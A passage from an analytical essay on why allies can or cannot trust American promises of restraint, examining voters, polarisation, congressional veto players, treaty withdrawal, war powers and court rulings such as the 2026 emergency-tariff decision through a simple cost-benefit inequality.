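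Partners must also expect a domestic penalty for it to reassure them. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, surveyed 1,404 Americans in October 2025 about an unnamed country that threatens an American base and then does nothing. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to fall by 27.1 percentage points in a democracy and 30.0 in a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. This weakens the idea that foreigners see democratic leaders as more bound by their public statements than dictators are, although a Danish diplomat, for example, presumably knows more about American elections than the respondents knew about the unnamed country.

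### Whether leaders fear the penalty

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. One reason is that leaders seldom commit themselves to a specific response. They warn of "grave consequences" without saying what these are, and can later claim that the opponent did something the warning did not cover. A president who has promised to respect an ally can evade the promise in the same way. A promise that named the territory it covered and the means it ruled out would be harder to evade.

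Snyder and Borghard also concluded that the public cares more about what a policy achieves than about whether it matches the leader's words. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs did appear in a few crises, but the public in those crises was already hawkish, so the penalty for bluffing is hard to separate from the penalty for looking weak.

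Defenders of the theory can reply that leaders avoid reckless threats because they fear the penalty, which would then be effective without ever appearing in the record. Snyder and Borghard think leaders avoid such threats because bluffing is bad policy. Historical cases will not easily settle this, since a cautious leader would behave the same way for either reason. Snyder and Borghard also found that authoritarian governments did not reason about democratic leaders' audience costs as the theory expects. This is less of a worry for American allies, because democratic partners probably understand American politics better.

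### When voters benefit from the breach

If voters care mostly about results, a promise of restraint is most likely to be broken when breaking it brings them something they want, such as territory, cheaper goods or greater security. The president will say that the national interest requires the breach, and that kind of explanation removed the penalty in the experiment by Levy and colleagues.

When voters share the gain from breaking a promise, g rises and c falls, and both changes weaken the promise. In the earlier example, the gain is 5 and the expected punishment is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The promise still holds if only the gain changes, rising to 7, or if only the punishment changes, falling from 10 to 8, which lowers the expected punishment to 6.4. If both change, the promise fails because 7 is more than 6.4.

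Libya offers a rough historical test. Before dismantling its nuclear programme, Muammar Gaddafi's government repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. Cebul and colleagues note that the United States arguably broke those assurances by intervening against Gaddafi in 2011. Goldgeier and Saunders (2018), in *The Unconstrained Presidency*, recall that Republicans attacked President Barack Obama for "leading from behind" in Libya. That complaint was about how Obama ran the intervention, not about the assurances. But Gaddafi was fighting an uprising and the assurances dated from another president's term, so the case provides little evidence of how voters would react to the coercion of a friendly democracy.

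Voters have some reason to punish a breach that benefits them, because they may need other countries to believe American promises later. Worry about losing that trust was a prominent reason for disapproval in the study by Levy and colleagues. But the loss may not hurt voters for years, while the benefits of the breach can arrive before the next election.

### How party loyalty weakens punishment

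To punish a breach, voters who dislike it must also be willing to turn against a president of their own party. Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, argues that polarisation has made this less likely. In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026), an interview about a recent book, she describes three advantages that scholars attribute to democracies in foreign affairs: stability, meaning that policy changes little when leaders do; credibility, the ability to send believable signals to adversaries; and reliability, the ability to keep commitments to allies. All three depend on leaders having to answer to voters and to other parts of the government.

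Before the 2024 presidential election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to read about hypothetical crises between the United States and an adversary. Half the respondents imagined that Kamala Harris was president, and half imagined that Donald Trump was. Respondents tended to approve of a policy when their own party's president adopted it and to disapprove of the same policy when the other party's president did. This tendency was stronger among people with strong party loyalties.

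To see how this affects c, suppose 45 per cent of voters support the president, 45 per cent oppose the president and 10 per cent have no firm loyalty. If a broken promise turns away half of the uncommitted voters but no supporters, the president loses 5 points. If it also turns away a fifth of the supporters, the loss is 14 points. Opponents may be furious in both cases, but they don't add to the loss because they already opposed the president.

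The war with Iran that began in February 2026 followed the same pattern. It is close to a real case of a president entering a conflict after suggesting that the country would stay out. Myrick considers military intervention in the Middle East hard to reconcile with the "America First" policy on which Trump had campaigned. Yet in the early weeks a large majority of Republicans supported the war, while a large majority of Democrats opposed it.

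Polarisation can damage the other advantages too. A president who expects no help from the other party may make agreements alone, which a successor can easily undo, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal. Polarisation also makes the opposition a less useful source of information for foreign governments, which learn little from its objections to a particular promise if it opposes everything.

Parties may even gain from breaking a promise. Musgrave (2019), in *International Hegemony Meets Domestic Politics*, criticises theories in which the benefits of leading an international order give the leading state enough reason to maintain it. American politicians can oppose the policies that sustain this leadership to reward their core supporters or to set their party apart from its rival. For example, a candidate might win votes by calling allies freeloaders, even if the country is better off with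 the alliance. In the inequality, this adds a domestic political reward to g. The prospect of such opposition can also weaken cooperation before anyone breaks a promise, because partners who expect less from future cooperation have less reason to cooperate now, which makes the relationship less valuable to Americans. Musgrave thought the 2016 election illustrated this danger, but that the conditions behind the danger were much older and would have outlasted a different result.

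Myrick points out, however, that foreign policy divides American parties less than it divides those of South Korea, Taiwan or Israel. Both American parties still support defence spending, sanctions on hostile governments and investment in technological competition. This agreement may reassure a partner that wants protection, but it is less comforting to one that fears domination, because the parties can agree to build up American strength without agreeing to limit its use.

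### The unconstrained presidency

Hyde and Saunders (2025) go further in *The Unconstrained Future of World Order*, an essay in the journal International Organization. They argue that the United States now has in effect the foreign policy of a personalist regime, in which power lies with an individual leader rather than with institutions. In their view, democratic leaders could always escape scrutiny for a time, for example by acting in secret, but institutions would later constrain them again. They think this constraint has become very weak.

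They trace the change to three developments that began before Trump's presidency. First, news of a leader's failure no longer reaches nearly everyone, as leaders could expect when most Americans watched the same few television channels. Leaders can now speak to their supporters separately, and many people see little political news. Second, polarisation keeps those supporters loyal whatever the news is. Third, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave presidents wide powers that proved hard to take back. In Trump's second term, loyal advisers replaced officials who had restrained him in the first.

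The loss of independent officials matters because they are part of the elite audience. Experienced diplomats can argue against a breach, slow it down or explain its consequences to Congress. In 2018, Goldgeier and Saunders had already described the decline of these diplomats. The professional staff of the National Security Council, which works directly for the president, grew from about 50 under George H. W. Bush to 400 under Obama and took over work that the State Department used to do. Diplomats whose advice no longer counted had less reason to develop their expertise.

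An older view gives domestic politics much more weight. According to Harvard Magazine's *Dustin Tingley on the domestic politics of foreign policy*, Tingley and Helen Milner set out to refute the belief that the executive branch controls American foreign policy. Their book came out before Trump took office, but some later events support it. In 2017, for example, Congress imposed new sanctions on Russia against Trump's wishes, which Goldgeier and Saunders acknowledge as an exception.

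Trump's reversals are the best evidence that a president faces constraints. In April 2025 he imposed high tariffs on most of the world, then suspended many of them for 90 days after a sharp sell-off in American government bonds. That November, when voters were unhappy about prices and Republicans had just lost several elections, his administration exempted beef, coffee and other foods from tariffs. In January 2026 he threatened Denmark and seven other European countries with tariffs over Greenland. Share prices fell and some Republicans in Congress objected. Within days he had ruled out force and dropped the tariff threat, citing the outline of a deal.

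These reversals are hard to reconcile with a fully personalist foreign policy, because a president whom nobody at home could hurt would have had less reason to retreat. They also show that investors can punish a president within days, long before an election. But investors and shoppers were mostly punishing harm to themselves. In the Greenland dispute, a tariff threat against several large economies put American share prices at risk. A poorer partner, or one that Washington pressed more quietly, could not count on the same reaction.

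## How legislatures make promises harder to break

Voters and investors can punish a president who breaks a promise. A legislature can also block a breach that requires its consent. In the inequality, this veto lowers r, the chance that the breach gets past the checks. Congress lowers r much more when a president needs its vote before acting than when the president can act first and Congress has to find the votes to stop the action.

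### Veto players and the status quo

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, proposed comparing governments by how easily they can change policy, regardless of whether they are presidential or parliamentary or how many parties they have. This depends on their veto players, the actors who must agree to a change. In Greece, a vote in parliament is enough to change a law. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two-thirds of each chamber override the president. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart.

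A promise of restraint can be placed on a line from 0, where the United States never pressures its allies, to 10, where it coerces them freely. Suppose any change in policy needs the agreement of three veto players, whose ideal points are 3, 5 and 8, and each prefers policies closer to its own ideal. If current policy is at 4, the player at 3 will reject any increase and the other two will reject any decrease. The same deadlock protects every policy between 3 and 8, because any move takes policy further from somebody's ideal. A president at 8 who could act alone would move policy to 8.

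The player at 5 adds nothing to this deadlock, since any change that suits the players at 3 and 8 also suits the one at 5. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, describes such a player as "absorbed" by the others. A partner that only counts American institutions may therefore overestimate its protection. The protected range depends on how far apart the outermost players are. It is five points wide when they stand at 3 and 8, but would be two points wide if they stood at 3 and 5.

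Elections can also move the range. If the three players after an election stand at 6, 7 and 9, a policy of 4 lies outside the range, and all three would prefer any policy between 4 and 8. The partner is still formally protected by three vetoes, but no player wants to use one. This is another form of the type shift problem, because a veto protects a promise only while someone who holds it prefers the promise to the alternative.

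Real chambers have hundreds of members who disagree. Tsebelis shows that a chamber deciding by majority behaves roughly, but not exactly, like a single player near its centre, so small changes can pass where large ones fail. For example, President Bill Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed in Congress, but more modest changes passed later.

The same reasoning helps to estimate r. If a president needs the consent of three independent bodies, and each has an even chance of agreeing, r is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. In the earlier example the expected punishment was 8, so an attempted breach would be worthwhile only if the gain were above 64. If one party controls all three bodies and votes as a bloc, the three decisions become one, so r is 0.5 and a gain above 16 is enough.

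Tsebelis treated an American party with that much discipline as hypothetical. If one existed and held the House, the Senate and the presidency, the country would have a single veto player. In practice it had three, whose preferences were similar when one party held all of them, as in 1993 and 1994, and further apart when control was divided. Polarisation has since moved American parties closer to that level of discipline. In 2025 and 2026 Republicans held all three, so a breach that a Republican president wanted would have been much more likely to succeed than the formula for independent bodies implies. The Senate's filibuster, which lets a minority of 41 senators block most bills, gave Democrats some power to resist, but only over changes that needed a law.

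Research on economic policy also suggests that the veto players have to differ from one another. Kiesow Cortez's *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements* surveys work that found governments were more credible when they divided authority among policymakers who answered to different constituencies.

Cowhey (1993), in *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, argues that domestic constraints can hold a leader to a commitment even when international circumstances no longer do. This matters because few countries will offer more than token support to an arrangement such as NATO or the world trading system unless they trust the great powers to stand by it. Foreign governments therefore have a reason to prefer a president constrained by vetoes to one with a free hand, even though vetoes also make agreements harder to conclude. Cowhey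 compared the United States with Japan and traced differences in their credibility to their electoral systems, the division of powers within each government, and how well outsiders could see what each was doing.

The political scientist Lisa Martin developed the point in *Democratic Commitments* (2000). Most agreements require laws or money to implement, so if an executive ignores the legislature during negotiations, the legislature can obstruct the agreement afterwards. Involving the legislature early reveals its objections while there is still time to address them. Denmark's parliament, for instance, kept unusually close control over its ministers in European Union negotiations, and Denmark had one of the best records of implementing the resulting rules.

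However, each additional veto makes some performance promises easier to break. A promise to keep supplying an ally with weapons, for example, needs new money, so a deadlock in Congress is enough to break it. In October 2023 President Joe Biden asked Congress for more aid to Ukraine. Majorities in both chambers eventually supported it, but House leaders did not hold the decisive vote until April 2024. A restraint promise usually needs no renewal, so extra vetoes strengthen it, provided that the president must seek consent before acting.

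### Whose interests a veto protects

The best-known evidence that vetoes make a government's promises credible comes from English public finance. Before 1688 the Crown was a notoriously bad borrower. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent, then refused to repay the principal when it was due. The Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624 and paid neither interest nor principal until 1628. In 1672 it suspended payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

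After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown could no longer raise taxes or change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that these changes made the government's promises to its creditors believable. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, yet the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in 1731. This suggests that lenders thought the risk had fallen.

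Their explanation involves the other terms in the inequality as well as r. Parliament had removed two kings in forty years, so the Crown had reason to fear a high c. Parliament also agreed to vote enough taxes to pay for the government, which lowered g by removing much of the Crown's motive for cheating its lenders. In 1694, a group of creditors gained a further safeguard by founding the Bank of England to handle the government's loans. If the government stopped paying interest to the Bank, it would have trouble using the rest of the money it had borrowed.

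The timing is less clear than those figures suggest. Sussman and Yafeh, in a later paper with the same short title, *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even increased in the decades after 1688. For much of the eighteenth century, interest rates rose and fell with wars and political instability. If the new vetoes had been enough to reassure lenders, the premium should have fallen sooner.

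*Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (Stasavage 2002) argues that party politics helped keep Parliament from defaulting on government debt. Most members of Parliament were landowners, who might have welcomed a default because it would have let the government cut the tax on land. Creditors and financiers held only 10 to 15 per cent of the seats in the House of Commons, but they belonged to the Whig party, whose landowners needed their support on religious toleration, the royal succession and war against France. Whig leaders coordinated votes and could punish members who broke ranks. Between 1708 and 1710, a Whig majority in the Commons even voted to raise taxes on land.

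The rival Tory party was much less friendly to the creditors. Shares in the Bank of England fell by 20 per cent between July 1710, when a Tory ministry took office, and early November, just after the party won a landslide in the Commons. The government then had to pay more to borrow. In 1711 it turned short-term navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company, without giving the creditors a free choice. Interest rates dropped after the Whigs won both houses in 1715. Peace accounts for part of the drop, but rates were also lower than in earlier periods of peace. North and Weingast's list of selected loans skips from 1707 to 1721, so it leaves out the Tory years.

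In a statistical analysis of 1690 to 1730, Stasavage found that interest rates were about two percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses than when the Tories did. The number of loans is small, so the exact figure deserves little weight. *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage, 2007) used more evidence and dated the firm establishment of British credibility to 1715, when the Whigs gained unchecked control. Lenders apparently felt safest when one party held every veto, because that party represented them. In France, creditors had so little representation that supporters of one 1715 plan for limited government wanted it to make default easier.

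English creditors had their own members in Parliament, but a foreign partner such as Denmark has no vote in American elections. It needs legislators who will defend it for their own reasons, such as trade, family ties among their voters or a belief that alliances make the United States safer. Those legislators also need allies in their party who will vote with them in return for help on other issues. Such coalitions can be effective, but the partner may lose their protection in one election, as the creditors did in 1710. Party discipline may even work against the partner if its supporters belong to the party of a president who wants to break the promise.

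### How the United States leaves agreements

A partner that wants a lasting American commitment has some reason to ask for a treaty instead of an executive agreement. Even congressional-executive agreements, the kind Congress approves, need only a simple majority in each chamber. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko used survival analysis to study how long 7,966 agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 lasted. Treaties lasted longer than comparable congressional-executive agreements. Nyarko concludes that if the United States gave up treaties, it would lose a way to show how serious a promise is.

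Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that many agreements end because their makers intended them to. Nyarko treated an agreement as over when it disappeared from the government's annual list of treaties in force. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan concluded four short agreements on American farm exports, changing the products and quantities as conditions changed. Under Nyarko's measure, these agreements would look like repeated failures, although the two governments were cooperating throughout. In a random sample of international agreements, 76 of which involved the United States, Koremenos found that American executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have a fixed end date. But some permanent treaties may last because they require so little.

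Neither study shows that the Senate's vote itself makes an agreement last, because presidents may send the Senate the promises that already have wide support. A partner would still learn from the vote that the promise has support in both parties, since two-thirds of the Senate normally includes members of each.

But the two-thirds rule applies only to entering a treaty. The Constitution contains no procedure for leaving one, and presidents have made that decision themselves. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would end its 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan so that it could recognise the government in Beijing. The treaty allowed either party to leave after a year's notice, and Carter did not ask the Senate to agree. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without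 deciding who had the power to end a treaty. Four justices regarded the dispute as a political question that courts should not answer. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early, because Congress as a body had not opposed the president.

When the United States decided to end its defense treaty with Taiwan, Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979. The act preserved part of a performance promise by providing for arms sales to the island, but it did not include what Taiwan needed most, an obligation for the United States to defend it.

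Under the 2023 law on leaving NATO, a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, so 34 senators could block a withdrawal unless Congress passed such an act. The law also answers Justice Powell's objection that Congress had not taken a position. Koh (2025), in *Concentration of Power in the Executive*, cites Justice Robert Jackson's influential 1952 opinion, which argued that a president's powers vary with the support of Congress. On that reasoning, a president who left NATO in defiance of the statute would have a weaker legal case than Carter had. No similar law covers the defence treaties with other American allies, such as Japan and South Korea.

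The Iran nuclear deal had much less protection. Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme, and the United States and other countries lifted sanctions. President Barack Obama treated it as a political commitment and did not submit it as a treaty, which he was far short of the votes to pass. Congress had passed a law that gave it a chance to reject the deal, but 42 Democratic senators blocked a vote on rejection. During the negotiations, 47 Republican senators had written an open letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke any such agreement with the stroke of a pen. Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within its limits. The American opposition had given the Iranians an accurate warning, as the theory of open government predicts, but they had no way to obtain a firmer promise.

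The UN climate convention suggests that Senate consent might not have protected Obama's agreements from a later president. The Senate consented to the convention in 1992, but in January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from it without going back to the Senate. He had already left the Paris climate agreement in much the same way, though Obama had joined it without a Senate vote. Koh writes that Trump claimed the power to end the Paris agreement and the Iran deal at will, without even a pretence of consulting Congress.

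The difference may matter more for a president who wants to return. Biden rejoined the Paris agreement on his own authority in 2021. Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the climate convention under the Senate's original approval or would need a new vote. If a new vote is needed, 34 senators could block it, and the two-thirds requirement that was supposed to make the commitment firm would help keep the United States out.

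Elliott Abrams, who served in the Reagan administration, thinks short-lived commitments will become normal. In *Congress Checks Out*, he contrasts the containment of the Soviet Union, which lasted from about 1945 to 1990 under presidents of both parties, with a future in which policies last four or eight years. He remembers Reagan negotiating seriously with Congress over missiles in Europe. Presidents now rarely seek such support and get little from the other party when they do. Bipartisan agreement helped promises survive elections, and it was often the main protection for treaties that a president can withdraw from without Congress.

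### Using force without Congress

Presidents have used force hundreds of times since 1950 without a vote in Congress. Congress tried to recover some control in 1973 by passing the War Powers Resolution over President Richard Nixon's veto. The resolution requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to leave safely.

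The 60-day limit formally favours restraint, because the operation has to end if Congress does nothing, but presidents have found ways around it. In 2011 Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the American air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", so the limit did not apply. The limit would also come too late for many weaker partners, because a great power could occupy a small territory in far less than 60 days. Most legislators may never learn of covert operations.

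Congress can also try to stop an operation by passing a resolution. The 1973 law let it do this without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision made that procedure unusable in practice. Congress now has to pass a measure that the president can veto. It passed such measures over American involvement in Yemen's war in 2019 and over hostilities with Iran in 2020. Trump vetoed both, and neither came close to the two-thirds needed to override him.

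This reversal of the burden has a large effect on r. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president needs approval from two independent chambers and each has an even chance of giving it. He succeeds a quarter of the time. If he can instead act first, and each of the same chambers has a one-in-ten chance of finding a two-thirds majority to stop him, Congress succeeds only once in a hundred attempts. r therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.99.

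The votes of 2026 followed this pattern. On 3 January American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, without authorisation from Congress. Five Republican senators then joined the Democrats in a 52–47 vote to take up a resolution against further military action. Within a week two of the five changed sides, and Vice President J. D. Vance broke a tie to block it. A similar resolution failed in the House on a tied vote. When the war with Iran began on 28 February, again without authorisation, both chambers rejected resolutions to stop it within days. Any bill to protect Greenland would have needed Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

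*War and Responsibility* (Hulme, 2025) argues that Congress has more influence over war than these defeats suggest, because votes are a poor measure of it. A president who fights without authorisation takes the blame if the war goes badly, a penalty Hulme calls "loss responsibility costs". Unlike an audience cost, it applies even if the president has not broken a commitment. Legislators want to avoid blame too, so they often encourage a president to use force while refusing to vote for it. They can then praise the operation if it succeeds and attack the president if it fails.

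In Hulme's model of this contest, the president decides whether to ask Congress for authorisation and then how much force to use. Against a weak adversary, the president would use almost as much force without a vote as with one, so legislators have no reason to risk a vote. Against a strong adversary, a president without authorisation would hold back and eventually stay out, so legislators who want a war have to share responsibility for it. Presidents also avoid asking when they expect a refusal, which can explain why Congress approves most requests even if it would not approve everything a president wants.

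The record since 1950 fits the model fairly well. President Harry Truman entered the Korean War without authorisation from Congress, and about 30,000 Americans died in combat. No president has since begun a war on that scale without a vote. The deadliest unauthorised operations since then were in Panama in 1989 and Somalia in the early 1990s, and fewer than 25 Americans died in combat in each. President Lyndon Johnson said in public that he did not need Congress's permission to fight in Vietnam, but privately he was unwilling to do so without it.

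Hulme studied smaller operations by scoring what leading members of Congress said in floor speeches during nearly two hundred postwar crises. Presidents who used force without a vote nearly always had informal support from Congress. In October 1989, members of both parties attacked George H. W. Bush for failing to act against Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega. The Senate set aside a formal authorisation, then voted 99–1 for a statement that the president already had authority to act. When presidents went against clear opposition in Congress, they usually ordered an isolated strike or a deployment without combat.

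The study is good evidence that presidents pay attention to Congress, but the speeches cannot show whether members restrained the president or repeated a position that their party's president had already taken. The second has become more plausible as parties have grown more loyal. There have also been few full-scale wars since Korea, so a single exception would weaken the rule considerably.

Koh starts from similar behaviour and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that presidents take the initiative, legislators avoid responsibility and courts decline to intervene, so power collects in the White House. A president can now send troops abroad much more easily than make a binding treaty, which is the opposite of what a weaker partner needs if it wants both protection and restraint. Abrams also thinks that presidents have become freer, but expects narrow public support to make them avoid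 casualties. Hulme agrees on that last point, although Abrams sees Congress in retreat and Hulme thinks it has more influence than people notice.

The Iran cases show how much depends on casualties. Hulme suggested on Lawfare that Trump may have considered the American strike on Iran in June 2025 a low risk because Israel had already shattered Iran's defences. The war of 2026 was much larger, and the president began it without a vote. It would still not count as a full-scale war in Hulme's data unless more than a thousand Americans died in combat, however badly it damaged the other side.

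This is a serious limitation for a weaker partner, because the restraint Hulme describes comes mainly from the danger of failure. A small ally could inflict few losses on American forces, so a president would risk little by attacking it, and the theory doesn't predict any penalty for breaking a promise if the operation goes well. Informal opposition in Congress may help more. Trump's retreat over Greenland after some Republicans objected fits Hulme's account. But investors had reacted too, and Trump's threats had included tariffs, which carry no risk of military casualties.

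Congress is most likely to restrain a president when the president needs something from it, as the English Crown needed taxes. Presidents need money every year, and they are reluctant to veto a whole defence bill over one restriction. The defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 limits the use of funds to reduce American forces in Europe below 76,000 for more than 45 days, unless the Pentagon first certifies that it has consulted allies and assessed the consequences. A spending limit on seizing allied territory, like the one senators proposed in January 2026, could also pass as part of a defence bill. But presidents can still look for money elsewhere. In his first term, as Koh recalls, Trump used emergency powers to build a border wall with funds that Congress had expressly withheld. If a president did this again, a partner relying on Congress's control of money would need a court to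 enforce it.

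## What courts can enforce for foreign partners

A limit on spending or on war protects a partner from a determined president only if somebody can enforce it, and in the American system the courts do that. Federal judges hold office for life, so a president cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling. In the inequality, courts mainly affect r, the chance that a breach gets past the checks. But a court cannot start a case itself, and few disputes between the United States and its partners reach a judge who can rule on them.

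### What a court needs before it can act

A court can stop a president only if the plaintiff has standing, a law binds the executive, and judges are willing to decide the question. Plaintiffs have standing if they have suffered a concrete injury, the defendant caused it, and a ruling could remedy it. Foreign governments can often show an injury, and American courts hear their claims against private companies. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court let India sue drug manufacturers under American antitrust law. Suing the United States itself is much harder, because it is immune except where Congress has allowed lawsuits.

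Germany ran into this obstacle in 1999. Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, without having told him of his treaty right to contact the German consulate. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ordered the United States to do all it could to delay the execution. Germany then asked the Supreme Court to stop the execution. The justices declined, noting among other things that the United States had not waived its immunity, and Arizona executed LaGrand that evening.

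Even a plaintiff who gets into court needs a law that judges can apply, and a treaty may not be one. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had denied the same consular right to 51 Mexicans on death row, and it ordered new reviews of their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas, so the promise failed even though the president was trying to keep it. The Supreme Court held that the treaties bound the United States internationally, but that judges could not enforce the International Court's ruling unless Congress passed a law to carry it out, and that the president could not make it enforceable alone.

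Congress can also override a treaty with a later law. An 1880 treaty allowed Chinese labourers already living in the United States to leave and return. In October 1888 Congress barred them from returning, while Chae Chan Ping, a labourer from San Francisco with an official re-entry certificate, was sailing back. The Supreme Court accepted that the law broke the treaty but upheld it, so China could complain only to the political branches that had enacted it.

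Judges also treat some disputes as political questions and leave them to the elected branches. Four justices wanted to do this with the treaty on Taiwan's defence. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the Clinton administration linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied this and sued. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2010 because judges would have had to decide whether the attack was justified.

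This doctrine has narrowed somewhat. In 2012 the Supreme Court agreed that judges could rule on a law about the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem, despite its diplomatic sensitivity. But when the case returned in 2015, the Court struck the law down for intruding on the president's power to recognise foreign states. Judges could likewise agree to hear a dispute over the law against leaving NATO and then rule for the president. In the security cases they do hear, judges often defer to the president's account of the danger, as the Supreme Court did in 2018 when it upheld Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries.

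Courts would therefore be unlikely to stop a president who sent troops to Greenland. Denmark would face the immunity that Germany faced, and Greenlanders the political question doctrine that defeated the factory's owners. Individual members of Congress would probably fail too. In 2000 an appeals court rejected a lawsuit by members over the air war in Yugoslavia because Congress had other ways to stop the war. A whole chamber might do better. In 2020 the same court let the House sue over the money Trump had used for his border wall, though the Supreme Court set that ruling aside once the dispute was over. But a chamber controlled by the president's party would be unlikely to sue.

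### The ruling on emergency tariffs

The best evidence that courts can protect foreign partners is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. No president had used it for tariffs before. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), one set of tariffs applied to Canada, Mexico and China, and another taxed imports from almost every trading partner at 10 per cent or more.

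Small American businesses and twelve states sued. On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled six to three that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. Two justices appointed by Trump joined the majority, so the Court acted as a separate veto player even while Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House.

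This case met all the conditions that the earlier ones had failed to meet. American importers pay tariffs, so they had standing. Judges had a statute to interpret, which is ordinary work for them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* points out that the government had already conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. A president who sent troops abroad or withheld intelligence would claim to act as commander in chief and would not make a similar concession.

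Foreign governments benefited from the ruling because American importers wanted the same outcome. The governments' position resembled that of the English creditors who relied on Whig landowners for protection. If Washington had instead threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Denmark, no American business would have had a bill to challenge in court.

The ruling also came late. Lower courts had decided against the tariffs in 2025 but suspended their own decisions during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled, more than a year after Trump announced the first of them. A small extension of the inequality shows why delay matters. Let s be the chance that the courts eventually rule against a breach, and t the share of the gain that the government has secured by then and can keep. The expected gain is still r × g, but r now stands for the average share of the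 gain that the government can expect to keep:

r = 1 − s(1 − t)

Suppose s is 0.8. If judges act at once, t is 0 and r is 0.2. If the government secures half the gain before the ruling, t is 0.5 and r rises to 0.6. If nobody can reverse the breach, t is 1 and r is 1, even if the government is certain to lose in court.

Refunds could lower t for the tariffs, because the government would have to return what it had collected. The Supreme Court did not decide on refunds, and Reed Smith's *SCOTUS strikes down IEEPA tariffs, leaves refund question open* explains that the question fell to the Court of International Trade, which handles customs disputes. But refunds go to the importers who paid the tariffs, and cannot undo the concessions foreign governments made under pressure. In 2025, for example, the EU and Japan both made deals accepting higher American tariffs to avoid even higher ones, and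 Japan also promised large investments in the United States.

The ruling did not cancel those deals. The European Parliament postponed a vote on the tariff cuts the EU had promised, while Japan kept to its agreement and asked Washington not to treat it worse than before. Both had reason to be careful, because Trump had other ways to tax their goods. The ruling left his tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars in place because they rested on a 1962 law about imports that threaten national security. Within hours, he also announced a new 10 per cent tariff on most imports under a 1974 law that permits tariffs of up to 15 per cent for 150 days, or longer if Congress agrees.

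The Court's reading of IEEPA rules out tariffs, but the law's text still lets a president "prevent or prohibit" trade, so a president who cannot tax a partner's goods under it may be able to ban them. A president can also keep an emergency in force after withdrawing the tariffs it was declared to impose. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that Trump did this with tariffs on countries that supplied oil to Cuba.

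The ruling still helped foreign partners by making it harder for Trump to impose sudden tariffs like the ones he had threatened over Greenland. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that when Congress delegates its tariff power, it does so explicitly and with strict limits. Most of the other tariff laws require an investigation first or cap the rate and duration.

Judicial deference can also help a partner when the president wants to keep a promise. To free American hostages in 1981, President Jimmy Carter made a deal with Iran that required him to suspend lawsuits by American companies against the Iranian government. One company challenged the suspension. The Supreme Court found that IEEPA did not authorise it, but upheld it because Congress had long appeared to accept such settlements. A stricter court would have blocked the suspension, breaking a performance promise. The Congressional Research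 Service notes that the justices in the tariff case called that precedent "exceedingly narrow", so a future partner should not count on similar deference.

### The EU–US Data Privacy Framework

The EU has tried to get legal protection from American surveillance for Europeans, who could seldom win in an American court. American intelligence agencies collect large amounts of foreigners' communications, some of them from American technology companies. People who suspect the government is watching them usually cannot prove it, so they lack standing to sue. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by American lawyers, journalists and human rights groups for this reason in 2013. Most Europeans also have no rights under the American Constitution while they are outside the United States.

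The EU could insist on something better because American companies wanted its data. Since 1995 European law has generally barred companies from sending personal data to countries with weak data protection. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can allow transfers to a country by declaring its protection adequate, and has done so for the United States three times. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, struck down the first decision in 2015 and the second in 2020. Both times it found that American surveillance did not meet European standards for privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

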